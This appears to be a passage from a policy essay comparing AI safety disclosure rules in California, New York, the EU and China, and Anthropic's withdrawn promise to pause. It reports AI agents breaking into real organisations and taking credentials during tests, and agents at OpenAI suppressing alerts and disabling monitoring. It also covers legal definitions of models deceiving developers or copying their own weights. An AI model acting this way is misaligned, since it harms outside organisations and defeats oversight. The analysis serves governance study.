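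Foreign readers may not get the original account either. Anthropic wrote that its models took credentials, but China's state news agency reported that the company had found no evidence of theft or exposure of sensitive information (Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026)). Anyone in Beijing who relied on that summary would have missed the post's most damaging admission, and with it much of the reason to believe the rest.

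### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's best-known attempt to limit its own future actions was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in 2023. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this commitment as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

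The promise had always been less binding than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

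Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company couldn't achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the promise with a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It also kept its existing safeguards.

Williams and Freund report that when Anthropic broke its promise, some people lost trust in the company's commitments. Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But nobody could fine Anthropic. In Fearon's terms, the promise tied Anthropic's hands only loosely, and a foreign government that had counted on a pause should have discounted the promise from the start.

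The timing supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the matching protections ready by then without something like a pause. The promise had constrained Anthropic relatively little while those thresholds were far away, and Anthropic withdrew it before it became a heavy burden.

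Anthropic's disclosure can also be read more favourably. A company that only wanted to look safe could have kept the promise and used the footnote when it needed to. Anthropic instead said openly that it might go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. That made it look worse, and such admissions are easier to believe than boasts. Williams and Freund came round to a similar view, preferring honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't have kept.

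A foreign government can take the revision as evidence that Anthropic is candid about its plans and still conclude that the company is less likely to stop.

Neither law nor fear of exposure explains the revision well. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic had also kept its legal and voluntary promises apart. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and praised the law for ensuring that transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, which the company could change without asking anyone. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

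## What must companies disclose in California and other US states?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they can change them almost as freely as Anthropic could drop its promise to pause. They don't need permission, but they must post the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Much of the statute likewise lets the company decide how to manage its risks and requires it to describe those decisions truthfully and act on them.

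### Which companies and which risks

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed, what a company must disclose depends on two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Further training of an existing model counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

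Smaller frontier developers have to disclose very little to the public. With each new model they must publish their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Readers can't judge from this how dangerous the model is. Smaller developers must also report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute's penalties apply only to large developers. If a smaller company lied, the state would have to use another law, as it has in its suit against OpenAI.

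The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Their point was fair, though they also wanted a weaker bill. A foreign government that finds no safety framework on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or earns too little to be required to publish one.

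Nearly everything in SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

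The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. A rival government probably cares a great deal about how the American military uses American models, but it shouldn't expect to learn about that from SB 53 documents.

### What large developers publish and file

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and comply with it. OpenAI has already faced an allegation that its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex did not comply with its framework.

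According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for frameworks and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak safeguards can therefore comply if it describes them accurately and applies them.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, its transparency report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that voluntary model reports varied so much in detail that some models could seem safer than others when they weren't. Requiring all large developers to cover the same topics should reduce this problem, though each can still choose how detailed its summaries are.

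A model used only by the company's own staff doesn't need a transparency report. Instead, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. This duty alone doesn't require the company to assess anything, but the company's framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and the company must carry out any regular assessments the framework promises.

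Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
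- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions exclude many of the incidents in 2026. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations, but nothing in the company's account suggests that anybody was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report the break-ins under SB 53. The agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside OpenAI come closer to being reportable, because deception doesn't have to injure anyone to qualify. But the company makes the first judgement about whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

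From January 2027, the Office will produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report includes no incidents, a foreign government shouldn't conclude that no agents escaped.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers, but not smaller ones, from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

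On a plain reading, both bans cover blog posts, interviews and letters to a foreign ministry, as well as the documents that the law requires. They also cover some statements that are literally true. Suppose a company writes that the model it sells has never escaped from a test, but leaves out that a stronger internal version has done so twelve times. A prosecutor could argue that this accurate sentence misleads readers about how well the company contains its models.

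SB 53's ban on false statements is limited to subjects related to catastrophic risk. If Australian officials asked OpenAI what its agents took from their websites, a false answer might not concern catastrophic risk, and then SB 53 wouldn't prohibit it. The ban therefore helps a government less when it wants to know about its own losses than when it wants to know whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

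The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably not protect a company whose managers ignored an engineer's written warning and then said a test environment was isolated.

### Penalties and insiders

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined if it makes a prohibited statement, fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a false sentence that appears in ten reports might count once or ten times.

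If the attorney general decides not to sue for these penalties, neither a foreign government nor a company whose systems were damaged by an escaped agent can sue for them instead. The industry groups still thought the penalties were too harsh. They complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

The whistleblower rules may do more than the fines to discourage lying, because they raise the chance that someone will expose a lie. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company can't retaliate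 against them or use a contract to keep them quiet.

If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

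The protection does not cover employees' disclosures to foreign regulators or journalists. It also excludes contractors, and therefore outside testers and auditors, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. Staff at Irregular, which supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests, would therefore not have had the protection that Anthropic's own safety staff had.

### What the bill lost on the way

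SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for later offences. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

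Legislators then weakened SB 53 itself in response to opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed some kinds of incident to cases that cause harm. Before the last amendments, the bill that came back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025 required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Under the final version, they must describe how they "approach" each subject.

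Two other changes probably matter more to a foreign government than the smaller penalty. One removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, though Illinois has since taken up the idea. The other removed public access to risk assessments of models that companies use only in-house, and now only the state receives summaries. Publication would have given foreign governments their only routine way to learn about such models.

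The narrower incident definitions also leave out useful evidence. If a loss of control counts only after somebody has been hurt, the state may not learn of a series of near misses that would have shown a company's containment getting worse.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal pressure on state AI laws stops it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The changes brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

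| | SB 53 before its last amendments | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act before amendment | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| False statements | Prohibited, without a good-faith exception | Prohibited, with the exception | Prohibited if the company knew | Same as SB 53 |
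| Incidents to report | Some kinds counted without actual harm | Mostly cases of actual harm | Included failed controls and unauthorized use | Same as SB 53 |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Safety employees | Employees and contractors | None under the act |

The new rule on false statements may be an improvement. The earlier text, as National Law Review summarized it, prohibited companies from "knowingly" making false statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, doesn't require that the company knew a statement was false, and it isn't limited to those documents. It uses California's wording, so a company that wrongly denies any escapes, without having checked its logs, has to argue that the denial was reasonable.

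New York is stricter than California in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a company learned on 1 March that an escaped agent had injured somebody, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects. The state's new AI office must agree to any alternative schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that it has set quarterly deadlines.

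New York's maximum fine is higher for repeated violations. Ten false statements could cost a company up to $28 million there, compared with $10 million in California. Under New York's original figures, the maximum would have been $280 million.

Large developers can't develop, deploy or operate frontier models in New York without registering. The state will publish a list of registered developers, so a foreign government can check which companies have accepted that the law applies to them. The new office can also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, for instance about what a company learned after an incident. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers.

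The RAISE Act has no record of enforcement, but New York is preparing to enforce it. On 17 November 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From January, a false sentence in a framework could lead to lawsuits in two states. If each state independently had a 30% chance of punishing a detected lie, the chance that at least one would punish it would be 51%. In practice, one state might well leave the case to the other.

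### What a compliant document adds

Suppose two companies publish the same sentence: "Before we release a model that could help make a biological weapon, an outside laboratory will test its safeguards." One is a large developer and includes the sentence in its SB 53 framework. The other isn't covered by any disclosure law and posts the sentence on its website.

A year later, a foreign official can reasonably assume that the first company still has this policy, because it would have had to publish a new version within 30 days of any material change. The second company may have abandoned the policy without telling anyone. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly committee, Anthropic supported SB 53 by arguing that without it, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

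The promise is also somewhat more believable, because if the first company releases such a model without the laboratory test, it breaks its own framework and the state can fine it without proving intent. A ban on false statements, by contrast, does little to make promises credible.

A legal requirement to disclose can also help the official learn more from what a company leaves out. Suppose the first company releases a model that could help to make a biological weapon, and its transparency report doesn't mention a test by an outside laboratory. The official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the test took place. Assume that companies that have run such a test mention it 95% of the time when the law requires it and 60% of the time when they are free to choose, and that no company invents a test. The omission then lowers the official's estimate to about 5% with the law and 29% without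 it.

The ban on false statements explains only part of the difference. It covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, so it applies to a blog post by the first company much as it applies to that company's framework. The two companies do differ here, because the second can lie about its laboratory tests without breaking SB 53.

The official can't tell from any of this whether the safeguards are any good. If the first company had written that it would involve outside experts "where appropriate", it could have skipped the laboratory and argued that it had kept its word. Officials abroad can make the best use of SB 53 by keeping a dated copy of each framework, picking out the promises specific enough for a company to break, and checking every new transparency report against them.

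## What must companies disclose in the European Union?

The EU, a foreign government to American and Chinese developers, makes disclosure a condition of selling to its population of about 450 million. The European Commission can also question developers directly and, since 2 August 2026, fine them for misleading answers. Officials who rely on California's law can read only what companies publish, and they depend on the state to enforce the law.

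### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and adds more for models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk, though the Commission is reviewing that figure. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it in little more than a day. It also doesn't depend on revenue, so low earnings don't exempt a company with a powerful model from the stricter duties.

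*Article 53*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to document how they trained and tested their models and what the tests showed, but authorities see this documentation only if they ask for it. Providers must also explain their models' capabilities and limits to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The public is certain to see only the training data summary, which contains little information about safety.

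Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and attack. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

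### What signatories send to the AI Office

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) translates the Article 55 duties into specific documents, and sets out what they must contain and when they are due. Signatories of its safety and security chapter send most of their disclosures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

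In its safety framework, a company normally divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. It must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. A government planning its defences would value that forecast, although the company may give it as a wide range. The framework also describes who in the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing up the work.

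Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they write themselves. At least once a year, they must review their framework and record any breaches of it. They must send the AI Office the unredacted framework but not the record of breaches, so the office would have to know to ask for it.

The model report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim version. While California requires a summary of the company's risk assessments, the EU requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. The company must also describe the conditions that would undermine that justification and update the report if one of them occurs. It must supply all relevant test results and explain how it ran and scored the tests.

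For each relevant test, the report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five examples would have about a 67% chance of including at least one bad run if the model misbehaved in 20% of runs, but only about a 10% chance if it misbehaved in 2%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and 200 would raise that 10% to about 98%. Random samples are much less useful for very rare failures. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, so even a thousand examples would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of those six. The company must also add any runs that matter for understanding a risk, but it can only add those it has found.

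Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved or has good reason to suspect it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to an outside system;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

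California law probably didn't require Anthropic to report its three break-ins, but they look much more like reportable incidents under the code, if the Commission considers them serious. The code also requires much more detail than California does. The initial report must identify the victims and the chain of events. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must explain the root cause and any connected pattern of near misses.

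The code also provides for independent external evaluation. A signatory that releases a systemic-risk model without one must show that it met one of two conditions for skipping it. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to any reasoning it writes out before answering, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply to models that are similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Governments outside the EU may learn more from these evaluators than from anything the company publishes under the code, though the company selects the evaluators.

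Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken a safeguard. The chapter doesn't require them to publish incident reports. The AI Office therefore receives more than California's regulators do, but a reader in Ottawa may learn more from the disclosures California requires.

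| | SB 53 in California | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with some redactions | Full version for the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Test results | Public summary of risk assessments | All relevant results and random examples for the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Cyberattack that injures nobody | Usually not reportable | Reportable within five days if serious |
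| Outside evaluators | Company says how far they were involved | Company gives them access, with some exceptions |

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list did not include Meta, or DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers. Many of the 21 are small or specialised companies that probably have no systemic-risk model and therefore nothing to file under the safety chapter.

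Meta still has to evaluate any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU and report serious incidents, but it can propose its own way of doing so for the Commission to assess. This may not save it much work, because under the Commission's guidelines non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

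Officials outside the EU shouldn't treat a company's signature on the code as proof that the company complies or that its models are safe. The code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 53 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that meet formal European standards, although CSET describes signatories as benefiting from it.

### What the Commission can demand

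The European Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider must supply the information and remains responsible for its lawyers' answers.

EU law often distinguishes between a simple request, which a company may ignore, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. Mondaq explains that the AI Act makes this distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company that answers a simple request about those systems can still be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading. For general-purpose models, Article 91 provides only for binding requests, such as those the Commission sent in August 2026.

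The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to answer requests or refuse access to a model, but the official text of Article 101 is the better authority and contains no such reduction. A company that misleads the Commission therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties.

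The Commission can fine companies for negligence as well as for deliberate violations, which partly addresses the problem of honest error. A developer that told the Commission its agents had never escaped, without having searched its logs, could be fined even if it believed its answer.

On a plain reading, though, the fine for misleading information applies to what a company tells the Commission. Unlike California's ban, it probably doesn't cover blog posts. EU fines may therefore do little to make a company's public statements more credible to other governments, unless the Commission formally asks the company whether those statements are true.

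If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk across the EU, it can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that run it, and everything the company's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the testers do, so that the company can't learn which tests to prepare for.

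A company that reports a test score to the Commission now knows that the test can be repeated. Past events are harder to check, because repeating a test won't reveal whether an agent escaped last June. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises only for AI systems, not for the models themselves. The Commission would therefore probably have to rely on the company's records, which signatories must keep for at least five years after a serious incident.

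The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary grounds to find a violation. That power could worry a developer more than a fine. The Commission can fine a company only after hearing its side, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine.

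Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough people to use these powers fully. The unit that oversees systemic-risk models is small, and he cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

### Access to the market as leverage

The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

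The Commission therefore decides for itself how hard to look for false statements and how often to punish them. It doesn't have to guess whether an American prosecutor would punish a lie, or whether officials in Beijing would pass on what a Chinese company told them. A company's home state keeps some influence, because signatories may redact their model reports where that state's national security laws require it.

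A company will accept these demands only while the market is worth more to it than the cost of complying. If a detailed report costs a developer $50 million, mainly through the risk of leaks and lawsuits, the developer will file it to protect $2 billion in future profits but not $20 million. A small market also limits the fines a government can collect, because a company with no assets there can leave instead of paying.

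The EU has little leverage over models that companies keep out of its market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that some internal use can count as placing a systemic-risk model on the market, if the company builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. But a model that never leaves a laboratory in San Francisco probably falls outside the Act, even though its agents could still break into a European website. The model report gives the AI Office a partial view of unreleased models, since signatories must describe in general terms how their more advanced models may differ from the current ones.

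People in Europe can download an open Chinese model even if its developer has no revenue or staff there. The stricter duties still apply if the model poses systemic risk, but the Commission would probably struggle to collect a fine.

The United States could use the same approach with Chinese developers that want American customers. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom probably have rich enough markets to obtain detailed reports from American companies, though perhaps not access to model weights. India has very many potential users, but its leverage depends on how much companies expect to earn from them. China's market is large enough, but Beijing can't use it to pressure an American developer that doesn't sell there.

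Australia has less leverage than the EU because its economy is roughly a tenth of the size, so a developer might leave if the government demanded its model weights. It would be much less likely to leave if asked to disclose what its agents took from Australian government websites, which would be far less of a burden. New Zealand or Kenya would struggle to enforce even the smaller demand on their own. Estonia is smaller than either, but it benefits from the EU's combined market, and other small states could try to pool their markets too.

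A small state could also ask for a copy of the report a company has already prepared for the European Commission. This would take the company little extra work, although every new reader adds to the risk of a leak. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's compliance information if it proves useful and portable. A government's technical skill can also make up for a smaller market. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tested Anthropic's Mythos model before the Commission had access to it.

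## What must companies file in China?

China is another large market where companies must disclose information to reach the public. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), collects filings on algorithms and can ask a chatbot test questions before the public can use it. The heaviest duties in China depend on whether a service could influence public opinion, whereas those in California and the EU depend largely on how much computing power went into a model.

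### Filing an algorithm

China's first filing rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos and products that people see online. Companies file through an online system that opened the same day, and anyone can look up the published entries, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

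Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* applies to services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), roughly those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. The provider must file its name, the form of its service, the field it works in, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish within ten working days of launch. It must report any later change within ten working days.

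If the filing is complete, the national or provincial office of the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. Article 25 doesn't make the number depend on whether the answers are true. Officials can check the answers separately through a security assessment, in which the company must give them technical help and data.

In January 2023 a second set of rules extended filing to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. If a deep synthesis service could influence public opinion, both the company that offers it and the company that supplies the technology must file, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The search company Baidu therefore has one filing for its consumer chatbot, Ernie, and another for the products it sells to businesses.

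### Getting a chatbot online

Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the existing 2022 provisions. In practice, the CAC has added a second, much tougher procedure in which officials test the model themselves. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes the original filing as largely a formality.

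A company applies through the cyberspace office where it is based. It submits documents on its own tests, and its attachments include:

- a security self-assessment;
- the service agreement;
- its rules for labelling training data;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- a set of test questions.

The company also opens accounts so that provincial officials, or outside agencies working for them, can question the model. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. There is no official description of what the testers ask, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected them to look for forbidden content first.

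Companies that build a product directly on a model that has completed this process need only a lighter registration with the local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for businesses, warns that a company that substantially retrains such a model may need a full filing of its own, and that no published rule sets the threshold. A tool used only by a company's own staff generally needs neither a filing nor a registration.

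Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. For public chatbots, the interviews support Sheehan. A company may never be formally refused, but it can spend a long time revising its model while competitors are already online.

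The number of approved services has grown quickly. The latest figures come from a 20 November notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

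| Date | Generative services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these totals aren't counts of models or companies. Algorithm filings are more numerous. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records relating to generative AI, up to November 2025, and left out recommendation algorithms.

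The 6,000 records poorly reflect what the leading developers have built, because companies rarely file again when they update a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share a single entry. The European code, by contrast, requires a report on each model with systemic risk.

### One service, two files

Weibo, a social network similar to X, has a "hot search" list of trending topics. According to Weibo's public filing, the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and shares, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this. They then looked through the registry's user manual, which contains screenshots of the forms companies fill in.

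| | What the public can read about hot search | What the forms require for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The short formula above | A section on "algorithm strategy" |
| Training data | No list of data sets | The name and source of each data set used in training |
| Personal information | No detailed answer | Whether inputs include biometric or other personal data |
| Security | No self-assessment | A self-assessment as a PDF file |
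| Risks | No detailed plan | A section on risks and how the company prevents them |

The right-hand column comes from the blank forms because Weibo's completed ones are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a self-assessment is a thorough study or two pages of boilerplate. Sheehan and Du also found no sign that companies give officials the algorithm's code when they file, although some observers had assumed they do.

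Weibo's public formula for ranking topics doesn't show when staff would remove a topic by hand, which matters a great deal to anyone studying Chinese public opinion. Article 11 of the 2022 provisions requires companies to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to promote "mainstream value orientations" in places such as hot search lists. If two topics both have a popularity score of 100, and their coefficients are 1.2 and 0.8, a reader can use the formula to work out that the first ranks higher, at 120 against 80, but not when Weibo's staff would remove it.

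The regulator's copy presumably contains more, but Article 29 forbids officials to disclose the commercial secrets they learn from assessments and inspections.

### A small fine and a closed market

If a company uses false materials to obtain its filing, Article 33 requires the CAC to cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, the CAC also suspends updates to the service and fines the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. A company that fails to file faces the same range of fines if it refuses to correct this or the case is serious, unless another law sets a different penalty. The maximum fine is about $14,000, while California's is around 70 times as high.

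Losing access to users costs far more than a fine. If a chatbot earns $50 million a year in China, two months offline would cost its owner about $8 million, nearly 600 times the top fine. Companies have reason to take that threat seriously. A CAC campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled models one of its first targets, and by July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. That total also covers offences such as weak content filters and missing labels, so it doesn't show how many companies had failed to file or had lied.

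Foreign companies also file. Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), which reprints an official notice of 15 July, lists Apple Intelligence among seven newly filed services that run on phones. Qian found Tesla in the records too.

All this gives companies a strong reason to satisfy the CAC, but it gives them a reason to describe dangerous capabilities accurately only if the CAC asks about them.

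### Content comes first

Article 1 of the 2022 provisions lists promoting socialist core values ahead of national security and the public interest, and Article 6 requires companies to spread "positive energy". The deep-synthesis rules bar content that harms the "nation's image" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and providers of generative AI must also respect socialist values and avoid prohibited content. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of all three sets of rules, though the generative AI rules were still a draft at the time.

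The recommendation rules also prohibit unfair price discrimination and protect delivery workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* traces the rules to a concern that algorithms could manipulate opinion and behaviour without transparency or accountability. Many foreign governments share that concern, but in China the state decides what counts as manipulation. The same provisions that forbid companies to rig hot search lists also direct them to promote approved values on those lists.

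The test for who must file reflects these priorities. A company must go through the full procedure for a modest chatbot with a large audience, but not for a far more capable model that it uses only in its own laboratory.

### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

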